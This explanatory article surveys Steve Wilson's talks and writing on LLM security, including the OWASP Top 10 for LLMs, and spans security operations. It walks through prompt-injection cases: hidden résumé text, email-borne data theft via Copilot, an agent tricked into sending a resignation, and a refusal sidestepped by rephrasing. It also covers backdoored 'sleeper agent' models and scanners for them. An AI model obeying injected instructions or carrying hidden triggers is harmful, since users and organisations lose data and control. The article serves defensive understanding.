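# Steve Wilson's talks, podcasts and writing on AI security

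## Steve Wilson and his first arguments for LLM security in 2023

Steve Wilson is a Silicon Valley software executive who started the OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications, a free list of the main security risks in software built on AI language models. He founded an AI company in 1992, worked on Java at Sun Microsystems, and then went on to Oracle and Citrix. He took his first security job around the start of 2021, as the first chief product officer of Contrast Security, which sells tools for finding flaws in software. In November 2023 he took the same post at Exabeam, which sells software that looks for attacks inside company networks (*Exabeam Appoints Steve Wilson to Chief Product Officer*, Industry Today). Chris O'Malley, then Exabeam's chief executive, later announced Wilson's present title, Chief AI and Product Officer, in *AI at the Core* (2025). Both companies have sold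 products that fit the advice Wilson gives in public.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. In 2023, Wilson compared it to the autocorrect on a phone, which guesses the next word from the words before it. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, does much the same with a far larger network, and at that size it can hold a conversation, follow instructions and write code.

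OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes free guidance on secure software. An OWASP Top 10 is a list, written by volunteers, of the most serious security problems in one kind of software, with examples of each and ways to prevent it. Jeff Williams wrote the first one in 2001, for web applications, when most developers had little idea how to secure them. By 2023 Williams was chief technology officer at Contrast, where Wilson also worked.

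### How the list began

According to a chapter of Wilson's later book, O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, in the spring of 2023 he was collecting papers and blog posts about attacks on LLMs and using ChatGPT to summarise them. He then gave ChatGPT a few entries from the web list and asked for a Top 10 for LLMs in a similar format. He found the result interesting, so he sent it to Williams without mentioning that ChatGPT had written most of it. When he told the story in June 2023, on The Application Security Podcast's *Steve Wilson -- OWASP Top Ten for LLMs*, he left ChatGPT out and said that he had written a list for fun and felt a little embarrassed to show it. Williams thought it was better than most first attempts and told him to propose it to OWASP.

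The first draft, which ReversingLabs' *OWASP readies Top 10 for LLM app sec risk* reproduces in full, lists overreliance on LLM-generated content at number six. An LLM contributed to that draft, but its contribution to the final list was probably small. Volunteers had replaced half of the original entries by version 0.5, and they chose the final ten from more than 45 proposals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*.

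Wilson's announcement for OWASP (2023) went out on 23 May, and the kickoff call followed on 31 May. The group gave itself eight weeks to produce its list, because Wilson thought one due the following year would describe technology that had already changed. Trend Micro dates version 0.5 to 1 July. OWASP (2023) published version 1.0 on 1 August, about nine weeks after the call.

Wilson had expected 10 or 15 people in the world to care. By early June, 260 had signed up to the working group and 170 had joined the kickoff call. At version 0.5, OWASP (2023) counted over 370 experts who had joined and over 100 active contributors. For version 1.0, Infosecurity Magazine reported 15 core members, over 100 active contributors and over 400 community members. In its publicity, Contrast described the community members as a 400-person team that "created" the list, which overstates their role, since most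 of them had signed up without becoming active contributors.

The later numbers cover a wider project that now includes the list. In March 2025 OWASP (2025) reported over 600 contributing experts and nearly 8,000 active community members. In September 2026 OWASP (2026) announced that the project had passed 30,000 members on LinkedIn, where people can join with one click. Interest has grown much more than the number of people writing, which seems to have stayed in the hundreds.

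### Why the vulnerabilities needed names first

Wilson made his early argument most fully in the June 2023 podcast, recorded in the second of the eight weeks. He based it on the history of the web. Early web applications were very insecure, he said, because nobody knew how to build secure ones. OWASP's list then named the common flaws, so companies could train developers to avoid them and vendors could write tools that searched for them automatically. Wilson conceded that most web applications still have dozens or hundreds of known vulnerabilities, but said companies can at least manage them.

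Wilson argued that LLMs had put the industry back at the beginning. Companies were rushing features to market with "no foundational knowledge" of how to do it safely. The old flaws remained, since an LLM usually sits inside an ordinary web application, and Wilson blamed an early loss of user data at OpenAI on the web application rather than the model. But LLMs also added flaws that existing tools didn't detect, and nobody could write a tool to detect them without knowing what to look for.

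Wilson had personal reasons to distrust tools used before people understand the problem. At an earlier employer, the security team bought new scanners, ran them on his product's source code and filed a thousand tickets in a day. Dealing with the tickets derailed the product's development plan for about three months, and almost none of the problems were real. He told this story to explain how he came to security and did not connect it to LLMs, but it's a fair example of what happens when a company buys detection tools first.

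### Two comparisons for prompt injection

He spent the most time on prompt injection, a flaw in which text makes an LLM do what an attacker wants instead of what its developer intended. His usual example was a friend who asked ChatGPT for the top ten websites for pirated software. ChatGPT refused because OpenAI had built in guardrails, which check what goes into or comes out of the model. The friend then agreed that such sites sounded dangerous and asked for a list of the ones to avoid, which ChatGPT provided.

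That example does little harm, but the risk is greater when a company connects the model to its databases and the model can run code. Wilson pointed out that an attacker might then ask the model to find the other databases on the network and hand over their contents.

He first compared this with SQL injection, an attack familiar to security professionals. Databases take commands in a language called SQL, and a poorly written website pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a command. In one of Wilson's examples, a visitor who enters an SQL command in the username box might get back every customer's social security number. A chatbot has the same weakness because each message is untrusted text that goes directly into the system.

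The fixes for SQL injection don't work for prompt injection. SQL has a fixed syntax, so a programmer can write a pattern that recognises it, or strip out the special characters that let a visitor's text break into a command. Ordinary language has no such pattern to match, because a request to ignore the rules can take the form of a question, a story or a polite wish to stay safe, all in normal English.

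In June Wilson also said that SQL injection has no solution, only mitigations. That was wrong, and by the autumn he was calling it well solved. A parameterised query sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database can never run the text as a command. LLMs have no equivalent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that an LLM handles instructions and data in one stream and only predicts the next token, or fragment of text. He considers the SQL comparison dangerous because it leads web developers to expect an equally complete fix. Wilson mostly used the comparison to show where it fails, so the warning applies more to his listeners than to him.

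His second comparison was with phishing. Chris Romeo, one of the hosts, had asked whether training the model better would fix prompt injection. Wilson asked in return whether phishing was a training problem. Companies have trained their staff against it for twenty years, which helps, but people still fall for it. Wilson suspected that LLMs had a similar built-in limit. He had hoped someone in his working group would have the answer, since some members had spent five years on AI security at large companies, but they had no easy solution.

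This has held up well. In December 2025 OpenAI made nearly the same comparison, with scams and social engineering, and wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". I think Wilson went too far only if we take literally his remark that training the model was not the way to improve it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that searches for ways to fool the company's web-browsing agent. In one test the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox, and when the agent was asked to write an out-of-office reply, it instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks it had found and released the improved version. So training is worth doing, though OpenAI still uses other safeguards alongside it.

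It is less clear how often attackers succeed outside the laboratory. The working group ranked the 2023 list by vote, and prompt injection came first because members judged it the easiest flaw to exploit. Wilson told ReversingLabs at the time that later versions would draw more on real breaches, and the 2026 edition did. Prompt injection stayed in first place, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says few of these attacks reach a public database because companies work hard to block them. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if the experts had overrated the danger.

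### Partial defences

In June 2023, Wilson could offer developers only partial measures, some of which his group was still debating. The most promising, he thought, was a second LLM that only screens incoming messages. Developers would train it on examples of prompt injection, or have it check whether a question to an insurance bot is about insurance, and they would give it no access to the company's data. He reasoned that a model busy with insurance gets distracted and lets a sneaky request past. That is a loose account of how these models work, but the proposal doesn't depend on it, because a narrow task is easier to train for and an attacker who fools an isolated screener gets no data from it directly.

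The screener is itself an LLM, so an attacker can try to fool it too. Wilson half-jokingly imagined three screeners, trained on different data, taking a vote. He also suggested accepting only short prompts, because many attacks were long and convoluted. He thought this would probably reduce the problem without solving it. His other suggestions were to restrict what the model may output and to limit the rate of requests so that nobody can try 10,000 attacks a second. David C puts more weight on ordinary software rules that restrict what the system can do after an attack has succeeded.

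### Where safety meets security

The working group also argued more heatedly than Wilson had expected about what counts as a vulnerability. Several draft entries concerned human behaviour as much as code. Wilson had begun to say "AI safety" more often than "AI security", and he expected the distinction to become less clear.

Wilson used "safety" mostly to mean risks to the organisation that uses the model. A company that trains an LLM on customer records may be unable to delete one customer's data later, or to control which employees can extract it, and privacy regulators may object. The model's answers may also be biased. Romeo took the word to mean the safety of human beings, which is broader, and AI safety researchers also use it for systems that pursue goals their makers never intended. The first draft had an entry for "inadequate AI alignment", about models whose behaviour departs from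 their intended use. Version 1.0 had no entry by that name, though it kept overreliance and added excessive agency, which means giving an LLM more power than it can be trusted with. Wilson's prediction looks sound on this point, because the 2026 list ranks misinformation seventh, and a model can misinform people without an attacker.

### Contrast's product

Wilson said near the end of his June explanation that LLM security was for the moment "a research problem, not a product development problem". On 3 August 2023, two days after version 1.0 of the list came out, Contrast Security (2023) announced a product feature for prompt injection.

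The feature did less than the announcement might suggest. Contrast's software watches an application while it runs, and the new rule raised an alert when user input reached an LLM through OpenAI's official Python interface. These alerts show a security team where it is exposed. Nothing in the description indicates that the rule judged whether a message was an attack, and a chatbot working as intended also passes user input to a model. Contrast had automated the familiar task of tracing untrusted data through a program, but telling attacks from ordinary input remained a research problem.

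Wilson had already said in June that Contrast was looking at the subject and that tools could follow once the list existed. Still, two days is very quick, so work on the feature must have started before the list was final. In the press release, he spoke as leader of the OWASP project and, in the same quotation, praised his employer as the first to respond to the new "industry standard". He sounded more cautious later that August, when he recorded The Application Security Podcast's *Steve Wilson and Gavin Klondike -- OWASP Top Ten for LLM Release* with a fellow author of the list. Asked about tracking where models come from, he said almost everything in the field was still manual.

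### What he repeated that autumn

About a month after version 1.0, Wilson made much of the same case to a business audience on What's the BUZZ?, in *Secure Your LLM Against Common Vulnerabilities*. He again brought up the early web, the pirated software and the contrast with SQL injection. He broadened his earlier point about phishing to social engineering, the general term for tricking people into breaking security rules.

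He also explained indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the LLM will read. People had shown that a job applicant could put invisible text in a PDF résumé telling the screening software to recommend hiring them immediately. Some of the June advice is little use here, because a limit on prompt length doesn't suit an application built to read documents, and a rate limit won't stop an attack that needs only one résumé.

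This time he told companies to treat LLM output as untrusted and to begin with a small, useful task that needs only public information. He did not propose a screening model. He said a bank's customers might like to pay a bill by asking a chatbot, but the bank would be giving the model access to every account, which was "probably a bad idea" given what people then knew about securing it.

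## The conference talk on building LLM applications safely, 2024 and 2025

After the first list came out, Wilson turned its entries into a conference talk and kept revising it. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2024) is the slide deck for the version he gave to OWASP's Los Angeles chapter in May, and *Building Secure AI Agents* (2025) is the transcript of the version he gave in September at a Las Vegas conference run by the publisher IT Revolution. In 2024 he opened by asking people whether their companies were restricting generative AI, allowing it carefully or letting staff do as they liked. By 2025 the audience's problem had changed, and he was addressing people who would build their own AI agents, which are LLM-based systems that take actions with tools, often over many steps.

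Wilson gave other talks on the subject, including *Securing AI Apps with the OWASP Top Ten for Large Language Models*, which he and Klondike presented at the 2024 RSA Conference, a large annual security event.

### Prompt injection by way of a document

Both versions of the talk begin with prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. Wilson's examples were chatbots that users persuade to give dangerous instructions or a stranger's medical records.

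Wilson considered indirect prompt injection worse than direct, because it is the kind that affects agents. A user asks for ordinary help, and the application fetches a document and adds it to the model's input. If an attacker has hidden instructions in the document, the model may follow them as if the user had written them.

Wilson reused the résumé with invisible text from his 2023 interviews, but in 2025 he added examples from two large companies' products to show that this was "not a beginner's mistake". Microsoft's Copilot can read a user's email and help answer it. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make it collect the user's stored files and send them to an outsider, and Wilson said people kept finding new ways in after each Microsoft patch. In Slack, Salesforce's workplace chat service, people got AI agents to leak material from private channels. Wilson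 gave no sources for either case, though OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* cites a report by the security company PromptArmor on the Slack attack. Both cases were demonstrations, so they show that the attacks work but not how often criminals use them.

Security specialists call a program in Copilot's position a confused deputy. It has privileges the attacker lacks, and the attacker tricks it into using them on his behalf. The attacker in the Copilot case didn't need a password because Copilot could already open the files.

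### Air Canada's chatbot

The next risk Wilson discussed was misinformation, which the 2024 slides called overreliance. His main example was an Air Canada customer who lost money by following a chatbot's wrong advice. The airline refused to pay, so the customer took legal action and won. Wilson concluded that there are now "legal precedents" making companies responsible for what their bots tell people.

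The decision is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot told him he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which contradicted a page on the same website. Wilson remembered a dispute over one or two thousand dollars, but Moffatt claimed $880. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02, all in Canadian dollars.

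"Precedent" is too strong a word for the Air Canada chatbot decision. The tribunal is an online body in British Columbia that handles claims of up to $5,000, according to the law firm AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Decisions at that level don't generally bind other courts, and the tribunal didn't claim that this one would. The decision also rests on negligence, because the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. That leaves some room for a company that did take care. Wilson's 2024 slide also quotes the airline as arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", but those were the tribunal's words for what the argument amounted to.

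A bigger problem is that the example is poor evidence about LLMs making things up. Moffatt used the chatbot on 11 November 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. It may well have been an older, scripted bot repeating an answer that someone had written wrongly. The case still works as a warning about liability, because the tribunal said it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page.

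### DeepSeek as a sleeper agent

An LLM's supply chain includes the model itself, its training data and ordinary software libraries. Wilson's harshest criticism of this supply chain was of Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models, which he called a "dumpster fire". The 2024 slides cite the discovery of more than 1,600 exposed access tokens for the site, which could be used to get into the accounts of hundreds of organisations. By 2025 he was more worried about the models themselves. Scanners can read the source code of open-source software, but a model consists of billions of numbers, and he said there was "no way to scan" them for a vulnerability.

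Listeners often asked Wilson whether they could avoid sending data to China by running DeepSeek, a cheap and capable Chinese model, on their own machines. He agreed that they could, but compared it to inviting an enemy sleeper agent into the data centre, because they would be trusting a model they could not inspect.

A sleeper agent can be planted in a model. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent, meaning one whose model anyone can download, that secretly leaks data under a preset condition while giving the user a normal answer. The evidence on DeepSeek instead points to weak resistance to malicious instructions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* came out within days of Wilson's talk. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents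 on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. When a common jailbreaking technique was used, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The Commerce Secretary used the results to announce that American AI "dominates", so the government was not a neutral judge, but the gaps are very large. NIST's summary does not mention a planted backdoor.

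The security company CrowdStrike found the closest thing to a sleeper agent when it tested the downloadable DeepSeek-R1 model directly. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time in ordinary conditions, and 27.2% of the time when the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to do this on purpose, and suggested that training it to follow the Communist Party's line had given it bad associations with certain words. A company that hosted the model itself would get the same flawed code, so Wilson was right that self-hosting only replaces one risk with another.

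He also told the Las Vegas audience that an LLM is always somewhere between a confused deputy and a sleeper agent. On this evidence, DeepSeek was much closer to a confused deputy. The findings are also getting old, and although CAISI (2026) tested the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro, it published results only on its capability and cost.

The claim that there is "no way to scan" a model for backdoors is no longer true for small models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner caught 36 of 41 models with one kind of planted backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The largest model in that test had 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) found, without running the models, part of the trigger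 phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. But those models were even smaller, and an attacker who trains against the method can make it fail. A company downloading a very large model still can't get much assurance from a scan.

### Excessive agency and the product manager

Wilson's favourite entry on the list was excessive agency, or giving an LLM too much power. The working group had argued over including it in 2023, when almost nobody was building true agents. It follows from the earlier risks, because a model that attackers can fool or that makes things up does far more damage if it can also act.

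He illustrated it with *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the ship's computer, HAL, kills members of the crew by turning off their life support. Wilson blamed product management. Somebody had decided to let the computer control life support without human approval, and no security tool added afterwards would have made that a good decision. Wilson, himself a product manager, said that the people who choose a product's features need to understand these risks because they decide what the model will be able to do.

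People often ask Wilson whether this is just least privilege, the old rule of giving each piece of software only the permissions its job requires. He answered "kind of a little bit". Least privilege applies once a job has been assigned, and Wilson wants the company to ask first whether an LLM should have the job. For example, HAL's job was to run the ship, so it arguably needed access to life support, and least privilege might have left it in control. Similarly, the bill-paying chatbot he warned banks about in 2023 could have exactly the permissions it needed and still pay the wrong person.

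OWASP's definition of excessive agency is broader than Wilson's answer suggests, and it includes least privilege. The 2023 entry, *LLM08*, already named excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy as the root causes, and the 2025 entry kept all three. The 2025 entry also narrowed the advice on human approval from every action to only high-impact ones.

The entry has risen with each edition, as the other risks in Wilson's talk moved less or not at all:

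| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Misinformation (overreliance in 2023) | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |

According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the project collected 7,714 incidents for the 2026 ranking, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. The members' vote counted for three quarters of each ranking and the incidents for one quarter. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said that expert judgment and the incident record agreed most clearly on excessive agency. The gap was widest for misinformation; voters ranked it near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident data. Wilson had been treating misinformation as a security problem all along, and the incident data supports his view more than the voters' low ranking.

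Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, does not accept the new ranking. He told ReversingLabs that restricting an AI system also restricts its ability to find and repair its own security gaps. That could be true of a system working properly, but an attacker who has taken control of an agent gets whatever powers it was given for repairs. Maccherone's proposal therefore needs a separate way to tell when the agent has gone wrong.

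### The six steps of RAISE

Wilson's answer to all these risks is a checklist he calls RAISE (Responsible AI Software Engineering). The 2024 slides list its six steps under the heading "Safe LLM Development". In the invented example below, a furniture shop wants an assistant that reads customers' emails and drafts replies about deliveries.

1. Limit the domain. The assistant handles deliveries and nothing else. With a narrow job, it needs less data and fewer tools, and odd requests are easier to spot.
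2. Manage the model's knowledge. It needs enough information to answer without inventing things, but no confidential data it can do without. The shop supplies its delivery policy and the sender's own order. Ordinary software picks out that order, so the model never has access to the whole customer database. Wilson's slides advise assuming that users can see anything the model can reach.
3. Apply zero trust, which means treating everything that enters or leaves the model as suspect. A filter screens each email and attachment, and another checks the draft for strange links or other customers' details. The assistant has no way to send mail, so an employee reads the draft and presses the button.
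4. Manage the supply chain. The shop keeps a list of the model, datasets and add-ons it uses, which Wilson calls a machine-learning bill of materials. When someone reports a flaw in one of them, the shop can check whether it is affected.
5. Build a red team, a group that attacks the system in order to find its weaknesses. Staff send the assistant emails with hidden instructions before any customer uses it, and do so again when the shop changes the model.
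6. Monitor continuously. The shop logs everything that goes in and out, and looks for changes such as a sudden run of requests for old orders.

Suppose an attacker sends an email with hidden text telling the assistant to forward last month's orders to an outside address. The filter might miss the text, and the model might follow the instruction. But the assistant has access to only one order and cannot send anything, so the attack can produce only a bad draft. If that draft promises a refund and a hurried employee approves it, the shop may be held responsible for the promise, as Air Canada was for what its chatbot told a customer.

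OWASP's 2025 entry describes a similar mailbox assistant and recommends much the same restrictions: an add-on that can only read mail, a login with read-only permission, and a person who presses send. OWASP says logging will not prevent excessive agency but can limit the harm. In the shop, too, most of the protection comes from the first three steps. The fourth and fifth are harder for a small company, which probably can't inspect a model or employ a red team.

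### What he had changed by 2025

In Las Vegas, Wilson showed a slide with some of his old advice on preventing misinformation crossed out. He had once recommended fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a company's own examples. Now he called it a bad idea for anyone outside a leading AI lab, because it is expensive and, according to studies he did not name, damages the model's built-in safeguards. He preferred retrieval-augmented generation, the method the furniture shop's assistant uses, in which software looks up a few relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question.

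He had also dropped chain-of-thought prompting, the practice of telling a model to work through a problem in steps. Newer reasoning models do this without such a prompt, and he thought a model that could check its work against other sources was much less likely to misinform people. His views on human approval were "evolving", because people tire of approving every small decision.

He still recommended guardrails, and this time he demonstrated one, a free detector from Meta that scores prompts for signs of injection. A question about the weather scored 0%, and a prompt that told the model to send users to an outside website to reset their passwords scored 97%. The detector is close to the separate screening model he had imagined in 2023. Two easy prompts are little evidence of how it would do against a determined attacker, and Wilson immediately warned that guardrails still fail because attackers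 find ways to disguise their text. Better detectors exist, but they are large models, and checking a prompt can take longer than answering it.

To give developers a feel for this, he published a free set of deliberately vulnerable chatbots with guardrails that people can switch on and off as they chat. He also told developers to assume that something would get through and to log everything. That advice suits Exabeam, which was working on software to score the risk of individual agents, but it is also sound for companies that don't buy the software.

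### Is prompt injection any closer to being solved?

Near the end of the 2025 talk, Wilson said that hallucination, prompt injection and supply-chain risks were all better than two years earlier but "no closer to being fully solved". A large public contest supports both points for prompt injection. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes more than 400 people making over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but some models were hijacked far less often than others, and the more capable ones were not always more resistant. A company can therefore reduce its risk considerably by choosing its model carefully, but it can't eliminate the risk.

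More recent research aims to limit the harm a fooled model can do, rather than to stop it from being fooled. In most agents, the model that proposes an action can also carry it out, so anyone who fools the model can get the action carried out. *AgentCap* (2026) separates proposing an action from carrying it out. When the system approves a request, it issues a short-lived signed permit for one kind of action on one resource, with a limit on how many times the agent may use it. A separate gateway checks the permit before any tool runs. If the furniture shop's assistant had a permit only for sending replies, the gateway would stop a hidden instruction from making it export the customer database.

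Permits alone don't stop an attacker who changes the details of a permitted action, such as the address on a reply the assistant is allowed to send. *AgentCap* therefore also tracks where those details came from, so the system can treat text from a stranger's email differently from the user's own instructions. This is harder when the user wants the assistant to act on what the email says, as users of email assistants usually do.

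Wilson's remark is therefore right about the model but too gloomy about the system around it. In its 2026 list, OWASP takes the same direction as this research and tells developers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool. Wilson told ReversingLabs in 2026 that people now see prompt injection as unavoidable, like death and taxes, but that in 2023 it had felt comparable to SQL injection, which enough care could largely prevent. His interviews from 2023 are less hopeful than he remembers, since he was already comparing prompt injection to phishing and doubting that anyone had a fix.

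## The 2025 RSA Conference talk on security teams and AI in security operations

On 28 April 2025, Wilson gave a talk at the RSA Conference in San Francisco called "The Machines Are Learning, But Are We?" He asked whether the people who defend company networks were making good use of AI. According to Exabeam's *Media Alert* (2025), his case studies were the cyberattack on the British Library and the break-ins by the hacking group Lapsus$. He had already made much of the argument in a long podcast interview, ITSPmagazine's *From Overload to Insight* (2025).

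A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Most of its work is checking alerts. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine at a large university, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. When a detection tool reports that a computer has contacted a suspicious internet address, the analyst checks with an outside service whether the address is known to be malicious, finds out which machine contacted it, and looks up who owns that machine. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, and analysts copy values from one browser tab into another for much of a shift.

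The analyst looks for the machine in the SIEM (security information and event management), software that collects logs from across the network. It can also raise alerts by fixed rules, such as ten failed logins in a minute. User and entity behavior analytics (UEBA) learns what is normal for each person and machine and flags departures from it, so it doesn't need a rule for each attack. It should flag an accountant's login that is suddenly used from another country at 3 a.m. to download source code. An accountant working late on a business trip may set off the same alarm, so somebody still has to investigate.

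### Are security teams behind?

Wilson's complaint about slow learning was broader at first. His 2024 slides include the line "we are not learning fast enough" straight after the story of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that internet users turned racist within hours in 2016. There, "we" seems to have meant everyone who was releasing chatbots.

By the 2025 interview, Wilson was talking about security staff. Security companies had used machine learning on logs for about ten years, so he didn't think the staff were late to AI in general, but LLMs had confused them. He said they understood why they wanted the technology, but few knew it deeply, and they struggled to tell a good sales demonstration from a useful tool.

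That September he gave a fuller history in Watson (2025), *Exabeam's Steve Wilson on AI agents and the future of cybersecurity*. He said that security teams first tried to block AI with whatever defences they had, but that this "by and large" broke down after other departments proposed projects that would make or save money. In SecureW2's *‘Be Water’* (2026) he went further and said that chief information security officers (CISOs) "don't even get to vote" on coding agents, because 100% of developers already use them.

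Independent figures support the trend, but not the 100% figure. Forrester's *RSAC Innovation Sandbox 2026* (2026) reports a survey from late 2025 in which 50% of organisations were piloting agentic AI and 24% had it in production. Forrester added that security teams were "catching up after the fact", and repeated a start-up's story of a large company that found more than 600 agents it hadn't known about. The percentages cover every kind of agent, so coding agents could well be more common. But most organisations did not have agents in production, which suggests that many CISOs could still influence how agents were used.

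In early 2025, Exabeam commissioned Sapio Research to survey 1,000 security professionals in 17 countries. Of the executives, 71% said AI had significantly improved their teams' productivity, but only 22% of analysts, who use AI every day, agreed. More than half of the organisations had already restructured their teams because of AI.

### AI inside Exabeam

Wilson and David Rizzo, Exabeam's chief development officer, described their company's adoption of AI in *Too Late to the GenAI Party?* (Wilson and Rizzo, 2025). Wilson assumed that employees were already using AI tools without permission. He recommended choosing a handful of tools, putting them through a security review, connecting them to the company's login system and training people to use them. Employees are responsible for whatever they produce with AI. He also advised against mentioning prompt injection in this training because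 he said it would scare people away, even though his own list puts it first.

Wilson thought that giving everyone a chatbot improved their emails but did little else, and that the bigger gains came from using AI for specific jobs. Exabeam was getting about 50 requests a week to describe its internal security, each in a different format, and Wilson said an agent had made answering them 100 times faster. He also joined a team of eight, only two of them engineers, that spent a week rebuilding another company's product. They produced a working proof of concept that customers could try, but not a finished product.

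Wilson told Watson that LLMs had become "100 times better" at writing software in nine months, and that this helped attackers too, because hacking and programming require similar skills. He didn't cite a test, and an improvement of that size would mean doubling about every six weeks. The nearest measurements come from Rizzo, who said that the time Exabeam needed to deliver a code change had fallen from two days to eight hours, while the number of releases stayed about the same. Those figures measure a company's output rather than a model's ability, so they can't disprove the claim. But a year later, Wilson told SecureW2 that he could create a product in 30 days instead of 18 months, which is only about 18 times faster. The models had improved a great deal, but I wouldn't rely on the figure of 100.

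### The survey behind the charge of overconfidence

In the ITSPmagazine interview, Wilson accused defenders of "dramatic overconfidence". He cited a study with the research firm IDC, based, he said, on interviews with more than a thousand CISOs or other senior security executives. The executives rated their defences highly, but then admitted they could see little of their networks.

The survey dates from 2023, and its respondents were a broader group than he remembered. Moore (2024), in *A (Candid) TEN18 Analysis*, describes them as 1,155 security and IT professionals in North America, Western Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Over 90% believed their organisation was good or excellent at detecting threats. On average, they said they could monitor 66% of their IT environment. IDC did the research for Exabeam, according to Vigilance Security Magazine's *Overburdened worldwide security teams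 lack the visibility to defend their organisations*. Exabeam sells products meant to address the problem the survey found.

The two answers don't necessarily conflict. A company might be very good at catching attacks on the two thirds it watches, and those might be the systems that matter most. Marco Ciappelli, one of the podcast's hosts, raised a similar point when he asked whether the unseen part might be far from any attacker. Wilson replied by describing how much data companies produce, which doesn't answer the question.

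Moore, Exabeam's chief security strategist, also contrasts the high confidence with the 57% of companies that reported a significant security incident in the previous year. But a company has to detect an incident before it can report one. Respondents in Asia-Pacific had the lowest visibility, at 62%, and reported the fewest incidents, at 34% compared with 66% in North America. Samantha Humphries of Exabeam suggested that they were missing attacks. She may be right, but the survey results would be the same if they had suffered fewer attacks. By their own estimate, the companies surveyed have a large blind spot, which is worth fixing whether or not they are overconfident.

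### Filter first, then ask the LLM

Wilson counts the data a company collects as visible only if somebody understands it and can act on it. This is hard because a large company's security tools produce terabytes or even petabytes of logs. He complained that security vendors add to this volume by sending more alerts to prove their value.

He also cited the growth in CVEs, the entries in a public catalogue of known software flaws. He said they were up 40% in a year and that at that rate there would "soon" be more new ones annually than people on the planet. That would take roughly 36 years, starting from about 40,000 a year. He was partly joking, but 40% annual growth doubles the number about every two years, and few companies can double their security staff that often.

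Wilson considered it "just wrong" to think that an LLM could comb through a petabyte of logs, because the data would overload it, the bill would bankrupt the company, and the model would make things up. A rough calculation supports him. At about four characters per token, a petabyte of text is 250 trillion tokens. A model that takes in a million tokens at a time would have to read 250 million batches, which would cost $250 million at one dollar per million tokens. It would also struggle to connect clues across batches, and even a low error rate would produce a huge number of false findings.

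His design therefore starts with the older technology, machine learning of the kind used in UEBA, which removes 90% or more of the noise. The LLM receives what he called "kilobytes of insight". Removing 90% of a petabyte still leaves 100 terabytes, a billion times more than 100 kilobytes, so other software has to score the remaining events, group related ones into cases and pick out the few log lines that matter. The kilobyte figure makes sense if it refers to the evidence for a single case.

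That fits what Wilson told the Las Vegas audience about Exabeam's product. Its older software could find the one log line that pointed to an intruder, but a person might then spend hours working through dozens of follow-up questions (a slide listed 47). Wilson admitted that customers' need for experts to do this was limiting Exabeam's growth. Since the start of 2025, an LLM-based agent has asked the questions before the analyst opens the case.

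An LLM can also help with a petabyte of data if other software does the searching. Exabeam lets analysts search the SIEM in English, and the model translates the request into the SIEM's query language. The assistant that Banstola and colleagues built similarly chooses from a fixed set of lookups, uses each result to decide what to look up next, and drafts a report. It can only read data, so a mistake wastes an investigation but changes nothing on the network.

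Filtering first has a weakness, because the LLM never receives what the filter discards. An intruder who copies an employee's usual habits might not look unusual enough to become a case, and a better LLM won't fix that.

Wilson answered the question in his title by saying that people can learn from these tools. Beginners who search in English can see the query the model writes, and he said they soon learned to write their own. His only evidence came from his customers. The university analysts did something similar when they wrote their own investigation routines into the assistant's instructions, though most were students who had already learned to do the job by hand.

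### Three to five times faster?

Wilson told Watson that investigators using Exabeam's agents were "three to five times faster than they used to be". In Las Vegas that month, he said customers had told him this. Their feedback is useful, but people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

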